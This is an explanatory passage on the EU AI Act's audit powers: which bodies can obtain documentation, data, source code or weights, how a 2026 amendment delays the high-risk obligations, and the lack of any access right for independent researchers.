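Market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check whether products comply with EU rules, have powers that do not depend on a provider's terms. For high-risk systems, Article 74 of the EU's AI Act gives them full access to the provider's documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as their tasks require. The provider may have to grant this access remotely, for example through an API.

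Source code is harder to obtain. An authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks that the data and documentation allow, or found them insufficient. While the EU was drafting the Act, Google lobbied against heavier reliance on source code, claiming that there would always be better checks, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

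These provisions name data, documentation and source code, but not weights. A neural network's code defines how it computes, but what it has learned is stored in the weights, so an authority with only the code could not run either of the 2026 methods. The authority might obtain the weights through the wider investigative powers of EU product law, which apply alongside the Act, according to the law firm CMS.

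Two other articles extend the powers to more bodies:

- Article 77, in the wording adopted in 2024, lets authorities that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, request the documentation that the Act requires for certain high-risk systems.
- Article 75, in its original wording, gives the EU's AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over a system built on a general-purpose model by the same company. This could include a chat service that accepts pictures.

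An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 widened the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendment also extended the legal basis for processing personal data in some work to detect bias.

The same amendment delayed the duties on high-risk systems. For stand-alone systems in listed fields, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The listed fields include biometrics, so many face-recognition systems belong in this category. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review mentions medical devices among these products, so the later date would apply to many medical image classifiers. A general photograph tagger falls into neither category unless somebody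 intends it for one of the listed uses.

Until those dates, authorities cannot enforce the high-risk requirements, and providers do not have to produce the documentation that the Act will demand. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

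None of these articles gives independent researchers a right to data, code or weights. Researchers can send an authority their results, such as a gap between groups measured through the public API, and the authority can use those results to decide what to request. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, gives some researchers special access to data and systems, as Cen and Alur note, but its main audit duties fall on very large online platforms and search engines. Researchers might use it to study how a social network analyses its users' photographs, but probably not to examine an image API that a cloud company sells to other businesses.
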